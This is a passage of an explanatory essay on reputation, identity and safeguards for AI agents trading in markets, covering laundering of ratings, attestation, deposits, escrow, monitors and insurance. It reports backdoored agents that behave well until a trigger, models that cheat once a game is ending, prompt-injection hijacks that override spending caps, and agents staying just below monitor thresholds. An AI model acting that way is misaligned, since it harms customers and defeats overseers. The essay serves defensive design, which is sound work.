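Even if reputation deterred neither agents nor their operators, customers could still use it to choose between agents. Suppose eight agents fail 2% of their jobs and two fail half of them. If customers pick at random, 11.6% of jobs fail on average. If they all use ratings to avoid the two bad agents, the rate falls to 2%, even though no agent behaves differently. In Yang and colleagues' market, too, a low reputation reduces a dishonest merchant's sales whether or not the merchant reforms.

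Hu and colleagues also reject this use of reputation. They distinguish trust in an agent's commitments, which they consider impossible, from reliance on regularities in its behaviour, which they call "degraded" by silent updates and unstable personas. But degraded information can still be useful, and how useful it is has to be measured. Sarker and colleagues' Beta scores reliably identified the saboteur, even though the other agents made little use of them.

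The strongest counterexample is an agent that behaves well until a particular trigger appears. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and co-authors in which such hidden triggers persisted through safety training. A long record of good ratings from ordinary jobs would not reveal what the trigger does. Ratings are better at identifying agents that are consistently careless or dishonest.

Deterrence can make an agent's record a worse guide to its future behavior. An agent that ignores its reputation has no special reason to behave worse on its last job than on its first, so its record may stay reliable as long as its configuration doesn't change. The reasoning models in the donation game cooperated when they expected the game to continue and mostly refused when they knew it was going to end. An agent like that could earn an excellent record and then cheat its final customers once it learned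 that its operator was about to retire it.

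## What must an agent's identity contain for a record to attach to it?

An operator can replace an agent without telling anyone by changing its model and keeping its name. Suppose an agent that checks invoices has 980 good ratings and 20 bad ones, which give it a Beta score of 0.98. The operator then switches it to a cheaper model that fails one job in five. The agent's name, web address and signing key stay the same, and so does its score. If old ratings keep their full weight, the score falls below 0.95 only after the cheaper model has done about 194 jobs and failed 39 of them.

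Hu and colleagues use "container" to mean whatever carries the score, such as a name, an account or a web address. The agent's configuration can change while the container stays the same. They compare the agent to the ship of Theseus, whose keepers replaced its planks one by one, leaving philosophers to disagree about whether it was still the same ship. A customer doesn't need to settle that question as long as she knows whether the replaced part affects her job.

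An agent's name can fail to identify its configuration even when nobody is dishonest. AI companies regularly update the models behind their services without notice, so an agent's behaviour can change even if its operator does nothing. One name can also cover several agents if the agent that receives a job passes parts of it to others running on different models.

### Three ways to misuse the gap

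Hu and colleagues use the term config-swap laundering for when an operator earns a score with one configuration, then switches to another under the same name. For example, an operator under ERC-8004 can swap the model while the ratings stay with the token. Clean-slate laundering is their term for whitewashing. In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, modifies the copy and runs it under another name. The copier doesn't need the original's files. Hu and colleagues cite 2016 work in which Tramèr and co-authors replicated machine-learning models using only queries.

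Copying seems the least dangerous of these as long as scores attach to names, because the copy starts without ratings. Its operator can profit only from customers who judge it by its resemblance to the original. A platform could close that gap by attaching scores to configurations instead, but then a swindler could run an exact copy of the invoice checker, point to its excellent record and disappear with customers' advance payments. The record would still predict how well the software handles invoices, but not how the person collecting the money will behave. A useful record therefore has to identify both the configuration and the operator.

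### A name and a key

Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* introduces ANS, an open specification that ties an agent's name to an internet domain. Its sample name, ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, includes a version number. Before dealing with the agent, a counterparty can check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the matching cryptographic key. A public log of registrations makes it harder to alter them unnoticed.

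These checks protect against impostors, but they don't show who owns the domain or whether the agent does good work. Under ANS, each application decides what an agent may do. The specifications are still drafts, though developers can already try a reference implementation and libraries in three programming languages.

Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, goes further and claims that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version and whether its ownership has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to ANS and sells domain names, so it stands to gain if agents need them. In his example, a firm uses an agent to compare suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products.

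All three checks in ANS's sample would still succeed after this purchase. The change of owner would show only if somebody reported it to the registry. The nudge might require only a new line in the prompt.

### A responsible operator

Hu and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal by Chan and co-authors for persistent agent identifiers, which would work like the tail numbers on aircraft. An identifier would name the agent and link to the organisation that deployed it, its safety certifications and its history of incidents. Someone harmed by the agent would know whom to contact, and a customer could see earlier accidents.

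Hu and colleagues object that aircraft are physically stable. Modifying one leaves traces and requires a new certification, while an operator can change an agent silently. This shows that an identifier isn't enough, but the comparison is still useful. People would also learn little about a plane's safety from its tail number if airlines could rebuild their planes without telling an inspector. Agent operators would need a similar duty to report changes, and there would have to be some way to check that they comply.

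Verifying the operator makes it harder to drop a bad record, since founding a new company costs more than generating a key, but it doesn't prove anything about the agent's configuration. Proof, one of the companies already selling such verification, has launched x401, a protocol that website operators can use to ask who authorised an agent's actions. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Proof provides what it calls the first live implementation and plans to submit the protocol to an industry standards group.

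### Permission from a user

An operator may run an agent for thousands of users, and a shop that receives an order needs to know whether a particular user allowed the purchase. OAuth, a protocol nearly two decades old, handles this kind of permission for ordinary software. It lets someone give an application access to a calendar, for example, without sharing a password. The application receives a token, a piece of data that it sends with each request and that can limit what the application may do and for how long.

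South and co-authors (2025) proposed a framework for authenticated delegation to AI agents. Hu and colleagues place it among the schemes that attach trust to credentials and named endpoints rather than to the configuration that uses them. A token can show that a user granted a permission but not that she wanted a particular purchase, and a hijacked agent still holds a valid token.

Chains of agents make the problem harder. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Any of the three agents could have caused the mistake, so she doesn't know which one deserves the bad rating.

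In Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal, the user's software, each agent and each outside service record their own part of the transaction. A shared identifier links the records so that an auditor can later reconstruct who asked for what. They recommend keeping the records separate from the agent they describe, because an agent's own log can't settle a dispute with an outsider. They also allow each agent's operator to store its records, which is simpler but requires more trust in the operator. Either way, the system helps auditors find out afterwards what happened but wouldn't stop the agent from buying the ticket.

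Some products for delegation are already on sale. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes one from 1Password, a password-manager company. When Anthropic's Claude needs to log in to a website, the user approves the login with a biometric check and 1Password fills in the password directly, so the model never receives it. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore can't steal the password, but could still misuse the open session. 1Password says access ends when the task does.

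### A verified configuration

A counterparty can check what is running behind a name by using a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different number. In hardware attestation, a chip in the operator's server helps hash the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the operator can't extract. The counterparty compares this hash with the one on the agent's record. The IETF, which maintains many of the internet's core protocols, has an attestation framework called RATS. Kühlewind and Birkholz build on it but make attestation optional.

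A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted chip. The operator proves mathematically that a program with a certain hash produced a result, without revealing the program, so a company could keep its prompt secret. Hu and colleagues consider a 2025 proposal by Lin and co-authors the most serious effort of this kind.

In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe BAID, a system that ties together a responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity. They used a prototype to measure how much extra computation verification requires. They leave the cost of running the system on a blockchain, and the complete process of producing the evidence, to later studies.

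Matching hashes show that an agent's configuration hasn't changed, but they don't show whether it was good to begin with. Many operators rent a model that runs on an AI company's servers. Attestation of the operator's server then covers only the operator's own code, and the AI company would have to vouch for the model. A prompt injection can also take effect without changing the hashed files, so an agent that passes verification may still be following an attacker's instructions.

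A platform can instead look for changes in behaviour. Hu and colleagues propose behavioural fingerprinting, in which a monitor continuously checks for abrupt changes. The platform could also send secret test jobs. Suppose it sends a batch of 30 test invoices and investigates if the agent fails three or more. The original invoice checker, which fails on 2% of invoices, would trigger a false alarm in about 2% of batches. The cheaper version would trigger an investigation in about 96%. But an operator who learns to recognise the tests could send them to the old model and everything else to the new one. Hu and colleagues expect an arms race over fingerprinting as well.

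### When does a changed agent become a new one?

Hu and colleagues want any change to an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory to trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. They name the granularity problem this creates but don't work it out. No record accumulates if every change resets the score, but without any resets the score describes an earlier version of the agent.

With a strict reset, even a flawless agent that receives *k* ratings between changes can't score above

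(*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2).

Suppose an agent's reputation resets every time its configuration changes. If its operator edits the prompt every week and the agent receives 14 ratings a week, its score cannot exceed 0.94. An agent that saves something to memory after every job has a new configuration each time, so its next customer always sees a score of 1/2. Hu and colleagues might accept this, because they want to govern agents by constraints and monitoring instead of reputation. But a full reset after every change is too strict for anyone who hopes to keep using reputation.

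A strict reset also helps bad agents. An agent with one good rating and seven bad ones has a score of 0.2, but its operator could reset the score to 0.5 by adding a comma to the prompt, without needing a new name.

After an update, a platform could carry over part of the old evidence by multiplying both counts by a fixed share. The table shows how this would affect the invoice checker. The third column assumes the new version fails one job in five, and the last column assumes it works as well as the old one.

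| Share of old ratings kept | Score after the update | Jobs until a worse version falls below 0.95 | Jobs until an equally good version reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 194 (39 failures) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 14 (3 failures) | 0 |
| 2% | 0.94 | 0 | 10 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 30 |

Keeping a tenth of the ratings exposes the worse version quickly and does an honest operator little harm. But the right share to keep depends on the update, since correcting a typo should preserve more of the record than replacing the model. Operators have an incentive to call every change minor. Version numbers, such as the 1.0.0 in ANS's sample name, don't prevent this, because developers normally decide when a change gets a new number.

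Another method keeps the old record intact and estimates the probability that it still applies. Suppose nine in ten earlier updates left agents' behaviour unchanged, and the platform knows nothing about how an agent will behave after the tenth. On the day of the update, the invoice checker's score becomes

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.93.

If the next ten jobs go well, the score returns to 0.98. An agent like the old one would complete ten jobs in a row about 81% of the time, but under the Beta model an unknown agent has a 1 in 11 chance of doing so. Ten successes would therefore be good evidence that little has changed.

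If the first job after the update fails, the score drops to 0.51, because failures were rare before the update. This is harsh on an honest but unlucky operator, but 20 good jobs in a row would then bring the score back to 0.98. An agent with a score of 0.2 would rise only to 0.23 after an update, so it would gain almost nothing by making a trivial edit.

The method requires a good estimate of how often updates change behaviour, and the platform has to know that an update took place. It is also vulnerable to the old trick of building a record on ten easy jobs before taking a valuable one.

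### Rating the operator, the model or the agent

A platform could avoid many resets by rating operators instead of agents. An operator's record survives every update, and a bad rating reaches someone who can fix the problem. But the record averages over agents that may have little in common. If an operator runs ten equally busy agents, of which nine fail 1% of their jobs and one fails 30%, its overall failure rate is 3.9%, which would badly mislead a customer who hires the worst agent.

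Rating a model version pools evidence from every operator who uses it. This would help with shared weaknesses, such as planted text that hijacks any agent running on that model, but it wouldn't help a customer choose among agents that run on the same model with different prompts, tools and safeguards. The rating can also go out of date if the AI company updates the model without giving the new version its own name.

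A rating of the deployed agent, meaning one operator's configuration, most closely describes what the customer is buying, but it has the least evidence behind it, especially just after an update.

A platform can combine these ratings. Cairn pulls the score of an agent with few ratings towards 1/2. A platform could instead pull it towards the average of the operator's other agents or, if the operator is new, towards the average for agents on the same model. A careful operator's new agent might then start at 0.97 and a careless operator's at 0.6, and each agent's own ratings would gradually replace the starting value. An operator would gain little from relaunching a bad agent under a new name unless it could also pass as a different operator.

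A platform could treat a sale the same way. When the supplier in Sine's example buys the agent that compares suppliers, the platform could keep the evidence about the software and replace the old operator's average with the new operator's. The software's record should still count for less, because the supplier, unlike the old owner, has a motive to change the recommendations.

### Where standards stand in late 2026

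*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a version of the granularity problem that two working groups discussed in a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. One group maintains OAuth, and the other, WIMSE, works on identity for software that operates across several systems. They examined the distinction between a piece of software and one particular running copy of it, which OAuth has often left vague. If an agent creates a second agent to do part of a job, it isn't obvious which of these identities an outside service needs.

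The OAuth group had already met online several times in September to ask whether its long-standing assumptions suit agents that act with little human involvement. Flanagan (2026) stresses in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*).

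Work on auditing is at an earlier stage. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). She argued that existing standards each record part of what happens but provide no common way to connect a user's intent with the permissions and actions that follow. The IETF declined on July 6 but scheduled AUDIT for November, setting aside half an hour to discuss the group's scope and charter and ruling out presentations of draft solutions. The architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz published in September is an individual draft without official endorsement.

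The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also still gathering requirements. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February and received about 650 responses. In August the centre described problems it was already seeing, such as people giving their agents too many passwords and other credentials. NIST wants to start with basic requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated a task. Its identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, warned against asking users for consent so often that they stop paying attention.

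Some governments plan a more direct role. Biometric Update, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China has announced a unified identity framework for all AI agents as part of its first national standard on connecting agents. Estonia plans to assign digital identities to agents. A state register could make operators much easier to find, but its usefulness for reputation depends on whether it also records configuration changes.

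In August, the Australian report by Reid and colleagues listed identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Most current work addresses who acted and with whose permission. Neither AUDIT's request nor NIST's first list of requirements covers the separate question of how much of an agent's record should survive an update.

### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

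A permanent identity that helps customers judge an agent may also help companies track the person using it. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Those instructions reveal far more about her than a visit to an airline's website would.

The risk grows when several services can link their records. Suppose five services each hold one fact about a user, and each fact is true of one person in 20. If the facts are independent, only one person in 3.2 million fits all five, which may be enough to identify the user in a large city.

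Hu and colleagues defend monitoring by arguing that agents have no privacy interests and that the monitor checks the agent's compliance, not the content of people's interactions. That may not be enough to protect users' privacy, because an auditor may have to read the instructions of Flanagan's traveller to check whether her agent followed them. The records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose also include users' prompts and approvals.

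One answer is to disclose less about the user. Flanagan points out that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and that identifying software as an agent needn't identify its user. An airline might need proof that a customer has authorised a payment of up to $400, but it doesn't need to know her reason for travelling.

Users could also give their agents a different name for each service, so that the services can't easily combine their records. This protects privacy, but a good record with one service no longer helps with the next. Friedman and Resnick's blind signatures would keep a user's names in different communities separate while preventing her from taking a new name to escape her record within any one community.

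Zero-knowledge proofs might make some records portable without linking an agent's names. An agent could prove that it has a score above 0.9 from at least 100 ratings without revealing its name elsewhere or the exact figures. The figures should stay hidden because an unusual combination, such as 0.9387 from 1,204 ratings, could identify the agent. The system would also need a way to attach new complaints to the hidden record. Otherwise, an agent could keep presenting an old proof after its behaviour got worse.

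When a company offers an agent to the public, much of the conflict disappears if the public record names the company and the agent's configuration, and details about individual users stay in private transaction records. This separation fails when someone runs an agent only for herself, because she is both operator and user, so a public record of the operator is also a public record of the user.

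## Which safeguards have to stand beside the score?

Even if customers knew exactly who runs an agent and how it is configured, a bad rating would still come after the harm. A platform can reduce the harm an agent can do before that rating by limiting how often it acts, capping the harm from each act or detecting misconduct sooner. It can also arrange for someone to pay for the remaining losses.

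An agent that acts 1,000 times a minute acts 10,000 times during ten minutes of unnoticed misconduct. The total loss is $100 if each act takes one cent from a customer, and $50,000 if each takes five dollars. The table shows how different limits change the $50,000 loss.

| Limit | Loss in ten minutes, or until detection |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| $1 per act | $10,000 |
| 100 acts a minute | $5,000 |
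| Detection after ten seconds | $833 |
| All three of these limits | $17 |
| $500 a day in total | $500 |

The amount a thief can steal through a hijacked agent depends on how fast the agent can make payments, how large each payment can be, and how long the theft goes unnoticed. These factors multiply, so moderate limits on all three can reduce losses more than a strict limit on one. A $500 daily cap limits losses however fast the agent acts, but a thief could take another $500 each day until someone notices.

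### Slowing the agent down

A rate limit is the simplest of these safeguards, but it makes honest customers wait. With a limit of 100 acts a minute, a queue of 1,000 jobs that would have taken one minute takes ten. The platform has to apply the limit to each operator rather than to each name, because an operator with ten names could otherwise act ten times as fast.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers for markets where AI agents trade with one another, suggests a tiny tax on each interaction. At a tenth of a cent, the tax would cost an agent that acts 1,000 times a minute $1 a minute, which might discourage spam. But it would also add 10% to the price of a one-cent task, and it would barely affect a thief who takes $5 at a time.

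An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, stops activity only when something looks wrong. The idea comes from stock exchanges. Reid and colleagues recall the Flash Crash of 2010, when algorithmic trading helped briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US share values. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes halts in stages. A sudden rise in transactions might first trigger higher fees or a rate limit for one agent, and a wider emergency could pause all non-essential activity until someone analyses the problem.

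Agents may learn to stay just below the trigger, so the proposal keeps the exact conditions secret. A hard limit doesn't need this secrecy, because an agent that stays just below the limit is complying with it.

Circuit breakers also stop honest agents. If one agent in 1,000 is hijacked on a given day, a circuit breaker that catches 95% of hijacked agents but also stops 1% of the others will stop about ten honest agents for every hijacked one. That ratio may be acceptable for brief pauses, but it probably isn't for automatic bans.

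A stock exchange can halt trading because every trade passes through its computers. But an agent may use dozens of unrelated services, and Reid and colleagues found no mechanism that could stop agents across platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt. Operators can still limit their own agents' actions, tool use and total spending, though Reid and colleagues warn that choosing the thresholds is hard. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for prototypes of its proposed markets but reports no results from one, so its circuit breakers remain untested.

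### Limiting what each act can do

A spending cap in an agent's prompt is only an instruction, and a prompt injection may override it. The bank or digital wallet therefore has to enforce the cap by refusing any payment that would exceed it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that such limits are meant to increase what people can safely delegate, not to give agents as much freedom as possible.

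The wallet also has to check the cap at the moment of payment. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary company that mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only when negotiations began, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

Narrow permissions limit other kinds of harm. An agent that can only read a product catalogue and answer questions can't send out the payroll file, even after a hijack. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and co-authors in which a separate program controls where data may go. An attacker may still fool the model, but the program blocks any transfer that breaks its rules. However, an agent with narrow permissions can't handle unexpected requests.

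Human approval works only for rare actions. If a person needs ten seconds to check each action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute would keep 167 people constantly busy. A platform could require approval only for payments above $100, but a hijacked agent could then send $9,999 in 101 payments of $99, so the rule also needs a limit on the running total.

Signed permissions help establish later what the user approved. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed records show what the user authorised and what the merchant offered. The signatures don't prove that the shopping cart matched the user's request, and they exist only where merchants have adopted the system.

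*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes capping each agent's budget based on tiers that agents reach through robustness audits, but it leaves the design of enforcement to later work.

### Noticing sooner

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), also by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes oversight in three stages. Automated monitors flag suspicious transactions as they happen. Other automated systems can then freeze a payment or account while they collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. If an agent makes 1.44 million transactions a day and the monitors flag one in 1,000, that produces 1,440 flags. If the automated systems settle 99% of those, about 14 cases a day reach a person.

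A temporary hold does less damage than a ban when the monitor is wrong. It also limits sabotage, because a rival who hijacks an agent with planted text can interrupt the agent's business but can't immediately end it. A hold can still harm an honest seller, who may have to wait for money it needs to finish the job.

Monitors work best when the harmful act looks unusual, as a series of payments to a new account would. Like automatic ratings, they are less useful for failures that appear only later.

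After a platform detects a problem, other counterparties still need to hear about it. Reid and colleagues note that decentralised identity systems have no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Issuers instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents. If a credential lasts an hour, a hijacked agent could take up to 60,000 more actions with counterparties that rely on the credential. A one-minute credential reduces this to 1,000, but the agent has to renew it 1,440 times a day, and a fault at the issuer could stop every agent that depends on that issuer.

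Platforms can also delay transactions. Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods, during which a person can cancel a deal before it becomes final. A ten-minute clearance period would let the platform cancel all the thefts in the $50,000 example, if it noticed them within ten minutes. The delay would be useless for a service the customer needs immediately.

### Holding the money until delivery

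In escrow, the buyer pays a third party or a program on a blockchain, which releases the money once the seller has delivered. A seller that doesn't deliver isn't paid, even if it has no reputation to lose. But escrow protects only the price of the job. If an agent leaks a customer database during a five-dollar task, a five-dollar refund covers little of the harm.

*TessPay* (2026) proposes locking the money under terms the user has approved and releasing it when the agent proves that it carried out the task. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) explains why purchases need more than the instant payments that suit metered services. For example, an airline may reserve a seat for only a limited time, so the hold on the buyer's money has to end when the reservation does. Someone must also vouch that the airline issued the ticket, and any refund has to follow the fare rules.

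Escrow doesn't determine whether the work was done. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a separate service to make that decision. ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard for escrow, gives the decision to an evaluator, which can itself be an AI agent. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026), a survey of security risks, lists four ways to abuse this arrangement:

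- The seller bribes the evaluator.
- An attacker registers many evaluators so that one of its own is likely to be chosen.
- The same party secretly controls the seller and the evaluator.
- An attacker substitutes its own evaluator while the blockchain is processing the assignment.

The buyer no longer has to trust the seller as much, but now has to trust the evaluator.

*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tested the order of payment and service under x402. When the service accepted a payment authorisation and collected the money later, two deliberately timed failures left it unpaid for a completed request. Collecting the money first prevented this but could leave the buyer charged and without service, and retrying didn't restore the service. The ERC-8183 escrow also allowed a job to be completed after its deadline if the money was still in escrow. These tests show that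 the rules can fail in particular cases, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes a simulated escrow dispute between agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The platform agent had decisive evidence that the delivery record was wrong, but it held the money instead of refunding the buyer because it reasoned that conflicting facts required a hold. This is a single case, but it shows that noticing a problem doesn't ensure the right response.

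### How large must a deposit be?

A deposit gives an operator something to lose even if it doesn't care about its score. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *D* the deposit and *p* the probability that the platform proves the misconduct and takes the deposit. If the operator keeps the gain either way, cheating costs it *p* × *D* on average. Honesty pays when

*p* × *D* > *G*, or *D* > *G*/*p*.

For the agent that cheats 1,000 times a minute for ten minutes, the deposit must exceed these amounts:

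| Chance of losing the deposit | One cent per act (*G* = $100) | Five dollars per act (*G* = $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $200 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $500,000 |

The probability of detection is hard to estimate. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed governance system for AI agents, bases its minimum deposits on a similar condition and uses detection rates from 33% to 67% for one level of checking. For a gain of $50,000, the required deposit falls from about $152,000 at the lowest rate to about $75,000 at the highest. *AgentCity* also adjusts the calculation for groups of agents that collude.

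A good reputation can reduce the deposit. If proven misconduct would also cost the operator future profits worth *V*, the condition becomes *D* > *G*/*p* − *V*. With a 50% chance of punishment and $20,000 in future profits at stake, the deposit must exceed $80,000 instead of $100,000. But *V* falls to zero when the operator is about to retire the agent or can start again under another name at no cost. The deposit still works then, as long as the operator can't withdraw it before the last complaints arrive.

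A deposit sized for one agent also can't safely cover many at once. If an operator runs ten agents that can each steal $50,000 in the same ten minutes, they can steal $500,000 in total, so the deposit has to be ten times as large.

Large deposits exclude honest operators too. If money can earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up a $100,000 deposit costs $10,000 a year. An agent that earns $1 on each of 500 jobs a month brings in $6,000 a year. A spending cap that limited its customers' total losses to $500 would reduce the necessary deposit to $1,000 and its annual cost to $100, which the agent could afford.

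A larger deposit doesn't always make cheating less attractive. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models agent markets without persistent identities and finds that, under some conditions, a slightly higher deposit increases the temptation to cheat. Locking up more money lowers the profit from continued honest work, so the operator has less reason to stay. The paper covers only cases in which honest work remains profitable. Nobody seems to have tested whether real deposits make the operators of AI agents more honest.

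### When the thief didn't pay the deposit

The formula works only if whoever gains from cheating also loses the deposit. When an outsider hijacks an honest operator's agent, the outsider takes the $50,000 and the operator loses the deposit, so even a $1 million deposit wouldn't deter the outsider.

The deposit can still compensate the victims, and it gives the operator a reason to prevent hijacks. In Anthropic's coding test, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks by about two thirds. If an operator with a $50,000 deposit faces a 10% chance each year of losing it to a hijack, a similar reduction would save it about $3,400 a year on average, so it could justify spending up to that much each year on safeguards.

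*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that an independent AI overseer decide whether the agent's actions were malicious or negligent. If so, the deposit would go to the harmed party or to an insurance pool. An honest operator whose agent is hijacked could therefore lose the deposit if the overseer counts the hijack as negligence.

Paying the deposit to the harmed party creates an opportunity for fraud. A customer could plant the text that hijacks the agent, have an accomplice receive the stolen payment, and then claim the deposit as compensation. Sending the deposit to a pool removes this incentive, but real victims then have to wait for the pool to pay them.

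### Insurance and arbitration

Insurance spreads losses that a single deposit might not cover. In the earlier example, the expected loss from hijacks was two cents per job for an agent on Claude Opus 5. An insurer would have to charge more than that to cover its own costs. That premium is small for a job that costs several dollars, but it exceeds the entire price of a one-cent task.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes insuring individual monitored tasks instead of a whole product. The price would depend on what the agent does and which assets it could damage. Under a flat price, users whose agents only read documents would subsidise users whose agents move money. Before a loss occurs, the insurer could allow the task, send it for review, confine it to a restricted environment or stop it. The user would still bear part of any loss, which gives them a reason to be careful.

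Shared weaknesses make insuring agents risky. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents reading the same text, one case in 500 produced about 500 hijacks at once. If an insurer covered each agent for $10,000, the expected loss per case would be $10,000 in total, but the bad case would cost $5 million. The insurer would need reserves of 500 times the expected loss, or customers spread across models with different weaknesses.

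Insurers are already interested. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of QBE Insurance, presents a blueprint for AI insurance. But Hu and colleagues point out that insurers still lack the actuarial methods to price AI agents' risks.

Parties who disagree about who caused a loss need a procedure for deciding. Biometric Update reports that the American Arbitration Association has launched the Legal Context Protocol with a coalition that includes Google, IBM and Circle. The protocol lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, governing law and dispute resolution process. Reid and colleagues advise companies on a shared platform to agree in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods, but note that such procedures work only at human speed.

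Arbitration costs too much for small individual losses. If an arbitrator charges $200 an hour, one hour costs as much as 20,000 one-cent tasks. A platform could combine thousands of similar complaints against one operator if its records show that the complaints have the same cause.

### Checking the work itself

ERC-8004 was intended to match the strength of checks to the value at risk. According to Xiong and colleagues, low-stakes tasks would rely on ratings. For more valuable tasks, other parties could put up deposits, rerun the task and compare the results. Alternatively, the operator could supply a cryptographic proof or a signature from trusted hardware, either of which can also verify an agent's configuration.

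Repeating a one-cent task once at the same price to check the result doubles the cost, and having three checkers vote on the result would quadruple it. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the checkers need either tightly controlled settings or a judge to compare the answers. Cryptographic proofs generally take far more computing than the task itself. Trusted hardware adds less overhead to each task, but the operator needs suitable servers and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

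Recording the check can also cost too much. If a validation record costs as much as a rating, writing that record to Ethereum would cost more than five times the price of the task.

Random checks cost less. Repeating 1% of one-cent tasks adds about 1% to the total cost. An operator who fakes 1,000 tasks has less than one chance in 20,000 of escaping every check. By the deposit formula, a penalty of more than $1 for each fake caught would remove the gain. But a hijack that affects only one valuable task would escape random checks 99% of the time, so the platform should check every valuable task.

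None of the three methods proves that the work is good. If the agreed model mistranslates a contract, a second run may contain the same mistake, and a valid proof shows only that the model produced the translation. ERC-8004's own system for such checks is also still untested in practice.

### Should constraints replace reputation?

*Distributional AGI Safety* lists reputation as one of ten kinds of market rule, and combines these rules with minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. It argues that no single measure is sufficient, but several can protect the market if they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all miss the same 10%, for example because the same planted text fools them, one in ten gets through. Monitors and judges that run on the same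 model as the agents they check may be closer to the second case.

The plan requires a reputation system that resists Sybil attacks, but Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric score can do this. The plan avoids this limit by having every agent register under a verified legal owner before it enters the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* also relies on trusted issuers. A marketplace could sign a statement that a seller completed a deal, and a later buyer would accept it only if she trusted that marketplace. Both proposals therefore suit a supervised market better than the open internet.

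Hu and colleagues want constraints to make reputation unnecessary. In addition to configuration checks and monitoring, they propose automatically restricting or shutting down an agent that departs from its declared behaviour. They also fear that reputation systems create an appearance of governance and reduce the pressure to introduce real constraints. That is a good reason to require spending caps even for agents with high scores, but it doesn't show that a platform with caps should hide its ratings.

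Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reputation. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but they call this economic regulation rather than reputation. A platform that asks operators with a good record for a smaller deposit would be using both.

Constraints and scores also serve different purposes. A $500 cap limits what a hijacked agent can steal, but it doesn't help a customer find an accurate translation agent among several hundred. A high score may help her choose one, but it doesn't limit her loss if someone hijacks the agent an hour later. Hu and colleagues are right that the limits should not depend on an agent's good behaviour, but customers still need a way to compare agents within those limits.

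A score is most dangerous when it automatically loosens the constraints on an agent. If 1,000 good ratings raised an agent's spending cap from $500 to $50,000, a fast agent could earn the increase in a minute. Under a safer rule, bad ratings would lower the cap immediately, while good ratings could raise it only over several months and never beyond what the deposit and insurance cover.

On a platform with shared rules, Reid and colleagues recommend using reputation alongside approvals, binding commitments and dispute procedures. On the open internet, they advise operators to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it has seemed. A reputation system there would have to resist Sybil attacks and correct for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism. As of August 2026, they found no deployed system that did either.

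Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explored how their proposed mechanisms would work together. Safeguards that work separately could interfere with one another. For example, a false alarm that halts an agent for an hour could make it miss an escrow deadline and forfeit a deposit on work it would otherwise have finished.
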